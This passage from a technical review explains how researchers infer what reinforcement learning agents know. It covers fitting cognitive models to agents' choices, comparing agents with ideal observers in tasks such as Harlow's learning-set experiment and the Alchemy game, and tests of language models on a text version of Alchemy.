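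Even an agent that had memorised its first action for each goal, without any model, would hold information about the transition probability. To change its bet at the right value of *k*, it would have to store that value in some form, and the value gives the probability to within about 1/*n*. The theorem's conclusion is therefore hard to avoid, but as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

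They also conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. The theorem shows only that if model-free training produces a general agent, the agent's policy must contain the same information as a model. It does not rule out such training succeeding, and it does not address whether learning the model directly would be easier.

The proof for agents that can't see the whole state raises a more puzzling problem, because it holds even in a world where every state looks the same. After the first action, the best strategy in such a world is to move at random, since the agent will eventually happen to do *a* in *s* the required number of times. It could achieve its goal without ever knowing it had. All the evidence of knowledge comes from the first action, which requires the agent to know how likely each result is but not how to find its way around.

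The same paper points out that the result may not hold if the goals change slightly. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true states, an agent in the featureless world could do perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also break the proof, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead assume that the environment can restart. They test the agent repeatedly from similar histories and recover a model of what it will observe next, which is closer to what an agent with limited vision could be expected to know.

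The theorem assumes that transitions never change, so an agent that can pursue many goals may still fail to cope with reversed transitions. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that agents able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in their environment must have learned a causal model. The later paper shows that learning such a model can require more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

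Finally, the procedure measures the real environment by relying on the agent to be right about it. An agent that has a good model but plans badly could fail too many goals for the theorem to apply, although a decoder might still find the model in its internal activity. If the agent's beliefs are wrong, we can instead assume that it chooses nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The procedure then recovers what the agent believes its actions do, including its mistakes. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that the agent has one.

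## Fitting models of learning to an agent's choices

Stay probabilities reduce an agent's behaviour to a few numbers, and very different learners can produce the same numbers. Model fitting instead uses every choice. The researcher writes each candidate learner as a set of equations, calculates the probability it assigns to each of the agent's choices, and compares how well the candidates predict those choices. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) explains how to do this with people and animals. The method needs only a record of choices and outcomes, so it also works on a trained network.

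### Writing rival models

Suppose an agent chooses again and again between two levers, each of which pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. One candidate is the Rescorla-Wagner model, which has a rule for learning and a rule for choosing. It learns by the delta rule, the simplest model-free update, applied here to the value *Q* of the chosen lever *k*:

$$Q_{t+1}(k) = Q_t(k) + \alpha\,\big(r_t - Q_t(k)\big)$$

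It chooses by the softmax rule, which turns the values into probabilities:

$$p_t(k) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_t(k)}}{\sum_i e^{\beta Q_t(i)}}$$

Besides the learning rate α, the model has a parameter β, which sets how closely choices follow the values. If β is 0, the model chooses at random, and if β is very large, it nearly always takes the lever with the higher value.

Wilson and Collins describe four rival models for this task. In the first, the agent presses at random, perhaps with a bias towards one lever. In the second, it usually repeats a choice that was rewarded and abandons one that was not. In the third, it tends to repeat its recent choices whether or not they were rewarded. The fourth combines this tendency with the Rescorla-Wagner model. Wilson and Collins insist that every rival should have a real chance of being right, because beating an implausible model shows very little. They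 also recommend simulating all the models before running the experiment, and changing the experiment if the models behave alike in the planned task.

A model can also represent two competing hypotheses as the two ends of one parameter's range. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* fits simple reinforcement learning models to language models' choices between options with different payoffs. In these models, a parameter ω ranges from 0, where only a reward's absolute size matters, to 1, where only its comparison with the other rewards on the same trial matters.

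### The likelihood of the choices

In this example, the Rescorla-Wagner model has α = 0.5, β = 3 and a starting value of 0 for each lever. The agent presses the left lever and gets a reward, presses it again and gets nothing, then presses the right lever.

| Choice | Value of left before it | Value of right before it | Probability the model gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (rewarded) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
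| Left (not rewarded) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0 | 0.32 |

The likelihood of the three choices is the product of these probabilities, about 0.13. Over hundreds of choices the product becomes too small to handle, so researchers add up the logarithms instead. If *c* is the choice the agent made on each trial and θ stands for the model's parameters, the log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{LL}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t(c_t \mid \theta)$$

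Here the log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.20 − 1.14, or −2.03. A value closer to zero means better predictions. To estimate the parameters, a computer tries many values of α and β and keeps the pair with the highest log-likelihood. The search can settle on a poor solution, so researchers usually repeat it from several starting points.

### Comparing the models

A model with an extra parameter can fit better just because it is more flexible. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for each of a model's *k* parameters:

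$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2\,\mathrm{LL}$$

We prefer the model with the lower BIC. Suppose, as an invented example, that we fit two models to 1,000 choices. A model that fixes α at 0.5 and estimates only β has a log-likelihood of −520, and one that estimates both has a log-likelihood of −500. Guessing would give −693.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| α fixed, β free | 1 | −520 | 1,047 |
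| α and β free | 2 | −500 | 1,014 |

The second parameter adds a penalty of about 7 points but improves the fit by 40, so the two-parameter model scores better by 33. If the models were equally plausible beforehand, a difference of 33 means odds of roughly ten million to one in favour of the two-parameter model. But the typical probability that the model gives to a choice rises only from 59.5% to 60.7%. The evidence that α differs from 0.5 is therefore overwhelming, but the model leaves most of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

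The Akaike information criterion (AIC) works in the same way but adds a penalty of 2 points per parameter, regardless of the number of choices. Researchers can also fit the models to some of the choices and compare how well they predict the rest, which penalises models that fit chance patterns in the data.

### Recovering known learners

A model's win means little if the method would have picked it no matter which model produced the choices. To check this, researchers use model recovery: they simulate choices from each model, fit all the models to each simulated data set, and count how often the model that produced the data wins. Noisier, more random choices make recovery harder. In *Agent-Based Behavioral Modeling of Human Associative Learning*, researchers could recover two of their models at every noise level except the highest.

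Parameters need the same check, because a high learning rate combined with a low β can produce much the same choices as a lower learning rate with a higher β. *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems*, a study of anxiety and learning, simulated participants with known parameters and then estimated those parameters from the simulated choices. The true and estimated learning rates correlated at 0.8 or higher. If the correlation had been near zero, a difference in estimated learning rates between anxious and calm participants would not have been evidence that their true learning rates differed.

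A model that passes should then predict the agent's behaviour in a new situation. For example, we might fit the model to the agent's choices between levers whose payoffs drift slowly, then use it to predict how many failures the agent will tolerate before switching levers when the payoffs suddenly reverse.

### A learning rate that rises with volatility

With a learning rate of 0.5, the last reward from a lever has half the weight in the lever's estimated value, the one before has a quarter, and so on. With a rate of 0.1, the last two rewards have weights of only 10% and 9%. A high rate is better when payoffs change quickly, because old rewards soon become irrelevant, but when payoffs change slowly, a low rate reduces the effect of luck by averaging over more rewards.

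Wang and colleagues tested whether a meta-RL network with frozen weights would adjust in this way. One lever gave a reward with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. *p* changed often in some 100-pull episodes and rarely in others. The network's rewards were its only evidence of which kind of episode it was in. It lost less reward to bad pulls than a Rescorla-Wagner learner with α = 0.5, the best fixed rate for this mixture of episodes.

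A better score could have many causes, so Wang and colleagues fitted four versions of the Rescorla-Wagner model to the network's choices. They grouped the episodes into blocks of ten, each all fast-changing or all slow-changing, and estimated the parameters separately for each block. Every version had a free β. Two versions also had a free learning rate, and the other two fixed it at 0.5. One version in each pair also had a lapse rate ε, which allows for choices unrelated to the levers' values.

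The versions with a free learning rate described the network better by BIC, and the estimated rate was higher in the fast-changing blocks. Wang and colleagues then fitted the same models to the choices of the Rescorla-Wagner learner with α = 0.5. A free learning rate gave no benefit here, and the estimates recovered the fixed value. This control matters because fast-changing payoffs might have raised the estimates for any learner.

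Adding the lapse rate further improved the fit to the network. A Rescorla-Wagner learner would not need it, because the softmax rule already accounts for all of its randomness. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network's method is not exactly Rescorla-Wagner. One possible reason is that the two payoffs mirrored each other, so a failure on one lever was evidence in favour of the other. The standard delta rule does not update the other lever's value, so a network that used this evidence would sometimes seem to choose at random.

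The result is good evidence that the network gives recent outcomes more weight when payoffs change quickly. It does not show that the network stores a learning rate and raises it, because a learner that used Bayes' rule to track the payoffs and how fast they change would also produce higher learning-rate estimates in the fast-changing blocks.

### Bayesian and reinforcement learning models of mice

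*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on five mice. The mice chose between two ports. The correct port gave water 75% of the time, and the other never did. The ports swapped roles without warning after the mouse had earned 7 to 23 rewards.

A Bayesian learner tracks the probability that each port is correct. Suppose it is 90% sure of the left port. If we ignore the small chance of a swap in between, one failure there lowers this to 69% and a second lowers it to 36%. It would therefore stay after one failure and switch after two. The mice took about two and a half trials to move to the correct port after a swap.

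That is not conclusive, because a reinforcement learning model with enough extra features can behave similarly. Qü and colleagues compared a purely Bayesian model and a Bayesian hybrid with six reinforcement learning models. The simplest reinforcement learning model had separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. The others added features such as forgetting the value of the unchosen port, or learning faster when outcomes became less predictable.

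In the recovery test, the method generally distinguished the Bayesian models from the complex reinforcement learning ones, but it often picked the wrong model within a family. On the real choices, the two Bayesian models beat the simplest model by more than 500 AIC points on average, and four of the complex reinforcement learning models beat it by about 650 to 680. With only five mice, the difference between these four and the Bayesian models was not statistically reliable.

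The simplest model mispredicted the mice's behaviour when both ports had recently given water. Suppose a mouse gets water on the left, then on the right, and then gets nothing on the right. Because the wrong port never gives water, the water on the right showed that the ports had swapped, so the mouse should stay on the right. The simplest model still gives the left port a high value because the mouse has had no failures there. After such sequences, it predicted that the mice would change ports 43% of the time. They did so 21% of the time, and the Bayesian hybrid predicted 18%.

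The animals' choices could not separate the remaining models, so Qü and colleagues measured the release of dopamine, a brain chemical that many neuroscientists think signals the difference between actual and expected reward. The dopamine response to water shrank over a run of rewards but did not disappear. The Bayesian models predicted this, because they always include some probability that the ports have just swapped. In the reinforcement learning models, the expected reward kept rising, so the difference fell towards zero. The Bayesian models also matched the dopamine data better overall.

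### Tiny recurrent networks

In both studies, the researchers could only choose among models that somebody had thought of. Researchers can instead let a flexible system find the pattern in the choices, and then work out what it found.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next choice of an individual monkey, rat, mouse or person. Such a network has to copy the subject's choices, including mistakes, whereas an RL agent gets rewarded for good decisions. For the animals, networks with only one to four memory units outpredicted more than 30 hand-written models, including models with the same number of changing internal variables.

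Even a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 weights, whereas the hand-written models had 2 to 10 parameters. Ji-An and colleagues considered AIC and BIC unsuitable for comparing them and used held-out choices instead. The tiny networks also predicted the choices of simulated learners as well as the true models did, and the best network had as many memory units as the true model had internal variables. A network needed between 500 and 3,000 choices from a subject before it outperformed the hand-written models, although training it to imitate a larger network fitted to many subjects could reduce this to 350.

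With so few units, researchers can plot everything the network does. Ji-An and colleagues measured the preference for action A over action B as

$$L = \ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

and plotted how much *L* changes after each outcome. Suppose action A repeatedly goes unrewarded. In a model-free learner, the preference for A fades towards indifference. In a Bayesian learner that knows one action must be better, the preference passes through indifference and becomes a preference for B. The network fitted to one monkey followed the model-free pattern. But its learning rate also depended on how strong the monkey's current preference was, which none of the hand-written models allowed for.

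Ji-An and colleagues then made the same plots for a meta-RL agent they had trained on a two-step task. The agent resembled a Bayesian learner with a single belief about which state was better, much like the latent-state learner, rather than a model-based reinforcement learner. This supports the suspicion that a network can show the stay probabilities of a model-based learner without predicting where its actions lead.

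The agent matched the Bayesian model closely but not exactly. In that model, the next preference depends only on the current preference and the latest outcome, whereas the agent's also depended slightly on what had happened earlier. Before training finished, the agent did not resemble any known model. It also differed from the animals that had done the same task, so a model that suits rats or mice may be a poor starting point for describing a network.

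### Replacing one part of a model at a time

When a neural network predicts choices better than a hand-written model, the model is missing something, but the comparison doesn't identify what. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) replaces pieces of a model with small neural networks to find the missing part.

The 862 participants made more than 600,000 choices among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. The best hand-written reinforcement learning model correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to. An ordinary recurrent network predicted 68.3%, and random guessing would predict 25%.

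Eckstein and colleagues first kept the structure of the hand-written model but replaced its update rules with ones learned by neural networks. The new model could still use only the latest reward and an option's old value to update that value. It predicted 60.8% of choices, almost no improvement, and the rule it learned was close to the delta rule, so the form of the update rule was not what limited the hand-written model. After further replacements, the researchers concluded that people keep a richer memory of past events than one running value per option.

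The same approach could help with RL agents. If a flexible update rule did not improve the fit to the network that Wang and colleagues studied, the network's apparent lapses would have to come from something else, such as information that the Rescorla-Wagner model does not keep.

### Programs written by language models

Researchers can also search for models written as computer code. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly edit short programs that predict a subject's next choice. The search kept the programs that predicted best as the basis for further edits. It found programs that outperformed the best existing hand-written models for each of three species.

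A program that fits well can still be hard to understand. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, first searched for programs by fit alone, using data from humans, monkeys, rats and flies. The best programs predicted choices about as well as recurrent networks. But they were almost 13 times as complex as the hand-written models, by a measure that uses the number of operations and variables in code to estimate how hard it is to understand. A second search simplified the programs without letting their fit fall below a set level. Nearly all the resulting programs still fitted the data better than the hand-written models did, and the simplest were less complex than those models.

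For a four-option task like the one Eckstein and colleagues used, the programs suggested an odd rule in which the latest reward completely replaces the chosen option's old value, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward. A large reward several choices ago should therefore make people more likely to switch, because it has raised the average but no longer counts towards the value of the option that produced it. The usual delta rule predicts the opposite. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found the pattern that the new rule predicts. This is better evidence for the rule than the fit alone, though a new experiment would be a harder test.

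*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to artificial agents. Four language models and 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with exploitable patterns of play. Three of the language models won more often than the people.

The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often one move had followed another, which helps against an opponent whose next move depends on its last. The program for people predicted the language models' choices less well than their own programs did, even after the researchers refitted its parameters, so models written for humans may miss what an artificial agent does. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses and suggest looking inside the language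 models for the same mechanisms.

This kind of search still relies mainly on predictive fit. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds two of the checks that human modellers usually make: whether the data can determine a program's parameters, and whether the program's causal structure is consistent.

### Explaining an agent with a cognitive architecture

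A cognitive architecture is a general framework for modelling the mind, with ready-made parts for functions such as memory and attention. *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2020) uses the memory system of one such architecture, ACT-R, to model a deep RL agent.

The agent had to reach a goal guarded by a predator on a 10-by-10 grid. One good strategy was to stand still two squares from the predator, wait for it to attack, then slip past. Mitsopoulos and colleagues recorded 500 games by the agent and 500 by an expert human player. They described each moment by the angle and distance to the goal and to the predator, and the distance to each wall.

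The cognitive model stores these moments along with the move that followed each one. In a new situation, it weights each stored moment by its similarity to that situation and adds up the weights for each move. If moments with a combined weight of 0.8 were followed by standing still and the rest by moving left, the model stands still.

The model predicted about 85% of the agent's moves in games it had not stored. When the model played the game itself, it reached the goal 94% of the time, compared with 100% for the agent. It also reproduced a difference in style between the human, who walked straight at the predator before standing still, and the agent, which tended to approach diagonally.

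Mitsopoulos and colleagues explained single moves by calculating how much a small change in each feature would alter the model's decision. In their example, the angle to the goal mattered most just before the agent stood still, and the distance to the predator mattered far more when the agent did so. In *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* (2021), they extended the approach to the strategy game *StarCraft II* and argued that modelling people and agents in the same terms makes it easier to explain where they differ.

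This is weaker evidence about what the agent knows than the restless-lever experiment. The model imitates recorded moves without considering their consequences, so it would do well with almost any agent that acts similarly in similar situations. The 2020 paper doesn't compare it with a rival model. The researchers also chose the model's features, while the agent received an image of the grid. The explanation of a move therefore shows which features affect the model's predictions, but these may not be what affects the agent's choices. A direct test would be to change only the predator's distance and see whether the agent still stays in place.

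### Why the best-fitting model may still be wrong

BIC and AIC only rank the models that researchers compare. If the true process is not among them, a wrong model still ranks first, possibly by a large margin.

Choices can also look random only because a model fails to explain them. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) examines a task in which people choose between familiar and less familiar options. A standard model with few parameters treats any choice it cannot explain as random. It scored 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no better than a baseline) to 1 (perfect prediction), while neural networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39. Some of the choices that looked random therefore followed a pattern that the small model could not represent.

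In *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024) tried to distinguish noisy choices from a wrong model. They simulated three kinds of learner on the two-step task, then treated each kind's model in turn as the only one available. If a recurrent network predicted a learner's choices better than that model did, they judged the model to be wrong for that learner. This test was correct about 86% of the time.

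We can measure the noise in an artificial agent's choices directly, because the network outputs a probability for each action. Suppose these probabilities give the 1,000 choices in the earlier example a log-likelihood of −450. No model can be expected to do better on new choices. The two-parameter model's log-likelihood was −500, so the gap of 50 comes from behaviour the model doesn't explain, and the remaining 450 comes from the randomness of the agent's choices.

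Closing that gap would still not show that the network works as the model does, because the fitted variables might correspond to nothing inside the network. More data from the same task also can't always settle which model is right. If an agent reads the sign in the seven-square maze but the exit stays north, a model that uses the sign and a model that always turns north will predict the agent's moves equally well. If the model that uses the sign has one more parameter, it will have a worse BIC score, and we will choose the wrong model until we move the exit.

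## Comparing an agent with an ideal learner

Model fitting finds the best description of an agent among those researchers have thought of, but it does not show how much the agent could have learned but didn't. To measure this, researchers build an ideal observer, a reference learner that knows the general structure of the task, infers the rest from the evidence using Bayes' rule, and makes the choices that bring the most reward on average. They can also build learners that lack a particular piece of knowledge and see which one the agent resembles.

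Suppose an agent has 100 pulls on two levers, and has used ten of them on the left lever and won six times. One reference learner knows that the levers are linked, so that if one wins with probability *p*, the other wins with probability 1 − *p*. Another treats them as independent. If both learners began with every probability equally likely, both now estimate the left lever's chance of winning at 7/12, or 0.58. The first learner therefore estimates the right lever's chance at 0.42 and has no reason to try it. The second still estimates it at 0.5, but the true chance could be much higher, and with 90 pulls left it is worth finding out. So the two learners choose different levers on the eleventh pull, even if their total scores end up similar.

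### Linked levers

Wang and colleagues trained meta-RL networks on both kinds of lever. The linked levers came in four versions. In one, *p* could be any value from 0 to 1. In the others, *p* took one of two values: 0.1 or 0.9 (easy), 0.25 or 0.75 (medium), and 0.4 or 0.6 (hard). The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on every version.

Networks trained on linked levers did better than networks trained on independent levers on all the linked versions, but worse on the independent ones. Better training alone would have improved performance on both, so this crossover is good evidence that the networks had learned how the levers they were trained on were related.

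Training on the easy or medium version carried over well to the other linked versions, but training on the hard version did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge may constrain a network trained only on hard problems. However, an ideal learner would make the same choices in all four versions. It could keep a running tally, as in the two-step task, and count wins on the left and losses on the right in favour of the left lever. The networks trained on the hard version probably had not fully learned this rule.

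### Paying for information

In another task, the network had five pulls on eleven levers. One of the first ten, the target, paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the target, so that 0.2 meant lever 2. On the first pull, guessing among the ten ordinary levers brings (5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.4 on average, while the informative lever brings only 0.55. Over five pulls, the order reverses:

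| Strategy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Informative lever once, then the target four times | 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 |
| One guess, then the informative lever if the guess misses | about 17.4 |
| New ordinary levers until the target turns up | 11 |
| The same ordinary lever five times | 7 |

The trained network followed the best strategy. Thompson sampling, a standard method, pulls each lever with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one. It therefore never pulls the informative lever, which never gives the highest reward.

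The network may still have been following a fixed routine of pulling lever 11 and then the lever that its payout indicated. An ideal learner with only one pull would skip lever 11 and guess among the others. Wang and colleagues always gave the network five pulls, so their result does not show whether the network weighed the benefit of information against the reward given up to get it.

Giving up reward to get information and using that information are also separate abilities. Wang and colleagues had made the reward amounts easier to read by giving the network a separate input for each possible amount. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task without these separate inputs. Standard meta-RL networks learned to pull the informative lever first, as the ideal learner does, but they did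 not consistently use what it revealed, so their later choices differed from the ideal learner's.

### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment in which monkeys chose between two objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The food stayed with the same object for a set number of trials, while the objects swapped sides at random. Harlow then repeated this with two new objects.

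An ideal learner that knew these rules would have to guess on the first trial with each pair, but would always be right from the second trial on. An animal that slowly came to prefer the rewarded object would improve gradually on each new pair. After long practice, Harlow's monkeys behaved like the ideal learner. Harlow called this acquired ability a learning set.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a task for agents. The agent looked at a simulated screen, first at a cross in the centre and then at one of two photographs. Looking at the right photograph earned a reward of 1, and the wrong one −1. The same two photographs appeared for up to ten trials, on random sides. An ideal learner can expect 9 points from ten choices, since the first is a guess worth 0 on average.

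The best agents reached this level. They were tested with frozen weights on photographs they had never seen, so they could not have memorised during training which ones were rewarded. They chose correctly from the second trial on, whether or not their first guess had been right. Only 43% of the training runs with the better of two network designs reached this level, although the runs differed only in their random starting points. A test of one trained network may therefore reveal little about another trained in the same way.

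The same kind of agent later solved a harder version in which one photograph stayed for the whole episode and the other was new on every trial. If the agent chose the new photograph on the first trial and got a reward, it had to infer that it should avoid the photograph it had not chosen. An agent that only learned the value of what it had chosen could not make this inference.

### Comparing internal states

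An agent can make the same choices as an ideal learner without working in the same way. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues therefore compared both behaviour and internal states in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They trained recurrent networks on 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the ideal solution. Ten involved predicting outcomes, such as the next toss of a biased coin, and four involved choosing between two levers. The networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the ideal learner's.

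To compare internal states, the researchers gave both learners the same sequence of events and recorded their states at each step. They trained a separate small network to translate one learner's states into the other's. They then measured how closely the translated states matched the real ones, and checked whether they led to the same predictions or equally good choices. Two learners count as equivalent only if the translation works in both directions.

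Translating the networks' states into the ideal learner's worked well, but translating the other way was less reliable, probably because the networks kept information they did not need. To predict a coin's next flip, an ideal learner needs only the number of heads and tails so far, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. A network may be in a different state after each sequence, and a translation cannot map the ideal learner's single state to both.

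In the lever tasks, the researchers could also translate the states of untrained networks quite accurately into the ideal learner's states. An untrained recurrent network tends to reach a different state after each history, so a powerful enough translator can work out the counts from that state. Reading the ideal learner's beliefs from a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training put them there. The match in outputs is better evidence, because the untrained networks' outputs did not match the ideal learner's.

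Kuo and colleagues repeated the comparison on six kinds of task. Standard meta-RL networks earned close to the ideal reward in most of them, but their internal states differed from the ideal learner's. The internal states of networks that also learned to predict their next observation and reward matched the ideal learner's more closely.

This difference might matter when the task changes. In one task, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and treasure behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for finding the treasure, and loses 1 for listening for the tiger. Kuo and colleagues trained networks in a version where the tiger moved about and listening gave the correct location 70% of the time, then tested them with this accuracy raised to 80%. The predictive networks scored −15.9 on average and the standard ones −25.6. However, the standard networks had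 already done worse on the version they trained on, so their internal states may not be why they adapted badly.

### Alchemy

Tasks with levers and coins have very little structure to learn. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game with much more structure, but its rules are simple enough that the researchers could still build an ideal observer. The player dips stones in potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron to score their value. A game has ten rounds, each with three new stones and twelve new potions. The hidden rules, called the chemistry, stay the same for all ten rounds and change in the next game.

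The stones vary in size, colour and shape, but only eight kinds occur in any one game. They correspond to the corners of a cube. If we write a corner as three coordinates *c*, each −1 or 1, the value of a stone is

$$R(c) = \begin{cases} 15 & \text{if } c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 3 \\ c_1 + c_2 + c_3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One kind of stone is therefore worth 15, three are worth 1, three are worth −1, and one is worth −3. Each colour of potion moves stones in one direction along one set of parallel edges. Potions come in opposite pairs, such as red and green, that are the same in every game. If red makes stones larger in a game, green makes them smaller in that game. In some games, some edges are missing, so a potion has no effect on some stones that it would otherwise change.

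A player who knows the general rules can work out a chemistry much more quickly. Six colours can be matched with six directions in 720 ways, but only 48 of these give paired colours opposite directions. After seeing what one potion does, a player who knows about the pairs has 8 possibilities left, while one who doesn't has 120. Combining the 48 matchings with 32 ways for the stones to look and 109 arrangements of edges gives 167,424 chemistries.

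Wang, King and colleagues wrote three reference players:

- The ideal observer keeps track of every chemistry that fits what it has seen, and searches all possible actions for those that should bring the most points by the end of the round.
- The oracle does the same search but knows the chemistry from the start.
- The random heuristic dips a random stone in random potions until it is worth 15, then moves on to another. When the potions run out, it cashes in any stones with a positive value.

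They then trained two leading deep RL agents, IMPALA and V-MPO, which could both carry information from one round to the next. They also trained V-MPO on a symbolic version of the task, which describes the stones and potions in numbers instead of showing them. The table gives the average scores over 1,000 games with frozen weights. The last column rescales the scores so that the random heuristic is at 0% and the ideal observer is at 100%.

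| Player | Score | Position between the two |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 | −4% |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0% |
| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 | 7% |
| V-MPO | 156.2 | 8% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 100% |
| Oracle | 288.5 | 103% |

V-MPO's score of 156 is hard to interpret on its own, but comparing it with the reference players' scores shows that the agent did little better than a player that learned nothing about the chemistry.

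### Locating the failure

The symbolic version removes the need to interpret images or move a hand around a table. V-MPO still scored no better after a billion training games, so neither interpreting images nor moving the hand was the main problem.

The ideal observer experiments in the first round and needs fewer potions by the last. V-MPO used about as many in the last round as in the first. This could mean either that it never learned the chemistry or that it was efficient from the start, as was an agent that Wang, King and colleagues told the full chemistry, which did not cut its potion use either. The scores are needed to tell these two cases apart.

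The researchers also calculated what an ideal observer would have concluded from V-MPO's own experience. The results of V-MPO's actions were enough to rule out most of the possible chemistries, so the agent had seen the evidence it needed but did not use it.

To test whether an agent knows that potions come in opposite pairs, they wrote two simple models of a player. Both looked one step ahead and tended to choose the action with the best expected result, but only one had this fact built in. That model better predicted the ideal observer's choices, while the other better predicted those of the random heuristic and V-MPO.

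Next, they trained V-MPO with extra information. When its input included the full chemistry, its score in the symbolic version came close to the ideal observer's. When its input showed which chemistries were still possible, it scored almost as well, used fewer potions in later rounds, and behaved as if it knew about the pairs. V-MPO could therefore act on knowledge of the chemistry but had not learned to work it out. In the 3D version, the same information helped less unless V-MPO also received the symbolic description of the stones and potions, so the agent had apparently struggled to connect the chemistry with what it saw.

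In the final experiments, the researchers trained V-MPO to report the number of stones of each size, colour and shape, and the number of potions of each colour, while it learned to play. In the symbolic version, this brought its score close to the ideal observer's with no extra information during the test. Training it to report the chemistry itself helped less. Learning to count did not make the game simpler, so much of the original problem must have been that reward alone was a poor training signal. Alver and Precup instead attribute the original failure to Alchemy's complexity, which they think stopped the network from forming accurate beliefs about the chemistry.

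Wang, King and colleagues conclude that the agents failed specifically at learning the hidden structure. They argue that finding out what a deep RL agent knows, like finding out what an animal knows, requires detailed cognitive modelling. Their analysis supports this, since they could tell from the score that V-MPO had failed, but not why. They examined only V-MPO in this depth, so the diagnosis may not apply to other agents.

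### High scores with gaps in knowledge

Later agents scored much higher. In *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that scored 272.9 on the symbolic version, about 92% of the way from the random heuristic's score to the ideal observer's. They made the game easier to learn by having the agent choose a colour of potion instead of a particular bottle, and by penalising wasted moves during training. Without the penalties, the agent scored 236. When it had to choose particular bottles, it scored 156, about the same as V-MPO.

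AlKhamissi and colleagues then counted how often the agent used a potion that had no effect, when it could have inferred this from its earlier experience and one general rule. For example, if orange has made a small stone large, yellow must make stones smaller, so it will have no effect on a small stone. The ideal observer never made such mistakes. The agent made fewer than the random heuristic, but still made many that knowledge of the opposite pairs would have prevented. It also often failed to apply what it had learned about a potion to stones that differed in another feature. The agent had therefore not fully learned two of the game's basic rules, although it came within 12 points of the ideal observer.

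A low score can be just as misleading, because it can depend on how well a system plans as well as on what it has learned. In *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) trained a network to predict what would happen next in symbolic Alchemy, then used its predictions to search for good moves. The system scored 251.5 with 10,000 search steps per move. With the same network but only 100 steps, it scored 79.3, far below the random heuristic.

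Errors during training can show what a network relies on before it learns the full structure. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a small network to predict the effects of potions from examples that left out one pair of opposite potions. The missing potions always move a stone to the other half of the cube, but partway through training the network began to predict stones in the starting half more often. It had learned that neighbouring stones have related values, which helped it find the starting stone's three neighbours, but two of these are in the starting half. It later learned to predict the correct half as well.

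In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested language models, since replaced by newer ones, on a text version of Alchemy. Without help, Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini beat the random heuristic, while Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT-4o did not reliably beat it. None of the models improved significantly over the ten rounds, apparently because Gemini learned enough to do well in the first round, while the others did badly throughout.

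Sawyer and colleagues then gave the models the knowledge that an ideal observer starts with, which is the general rules but not the chemistry. Scores rose sharply for every model except Gemini, which was already doing well. Asking the models to summarise after each round what they had seen also raised their scores, and all except o4-mini then improved over the game. When the chemistry changed without warning after ten rounds, Gemini and Claude recovered only if they had summaries and some of the rules. ChatGPT-4o had done well before the change but then fell to the level of the random heuristic. Each result comes from only ten games, so small differences between the models mean little.

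### When there is no ideal to compare with

Wang and colleagues point out that the ideal strategy is too hard to compute for all but a few kinds of lever problem. Even Alchemy's ideal observer takes a shortcut by planning only to the end of the current round. It might score higher over the whole game if it gave up a few points early to learn more about the chemistry. But the oracle scores only 4.1 points more, and no player can beat the oracle on average, so the shortcut can lower the observer's average score only slightly.

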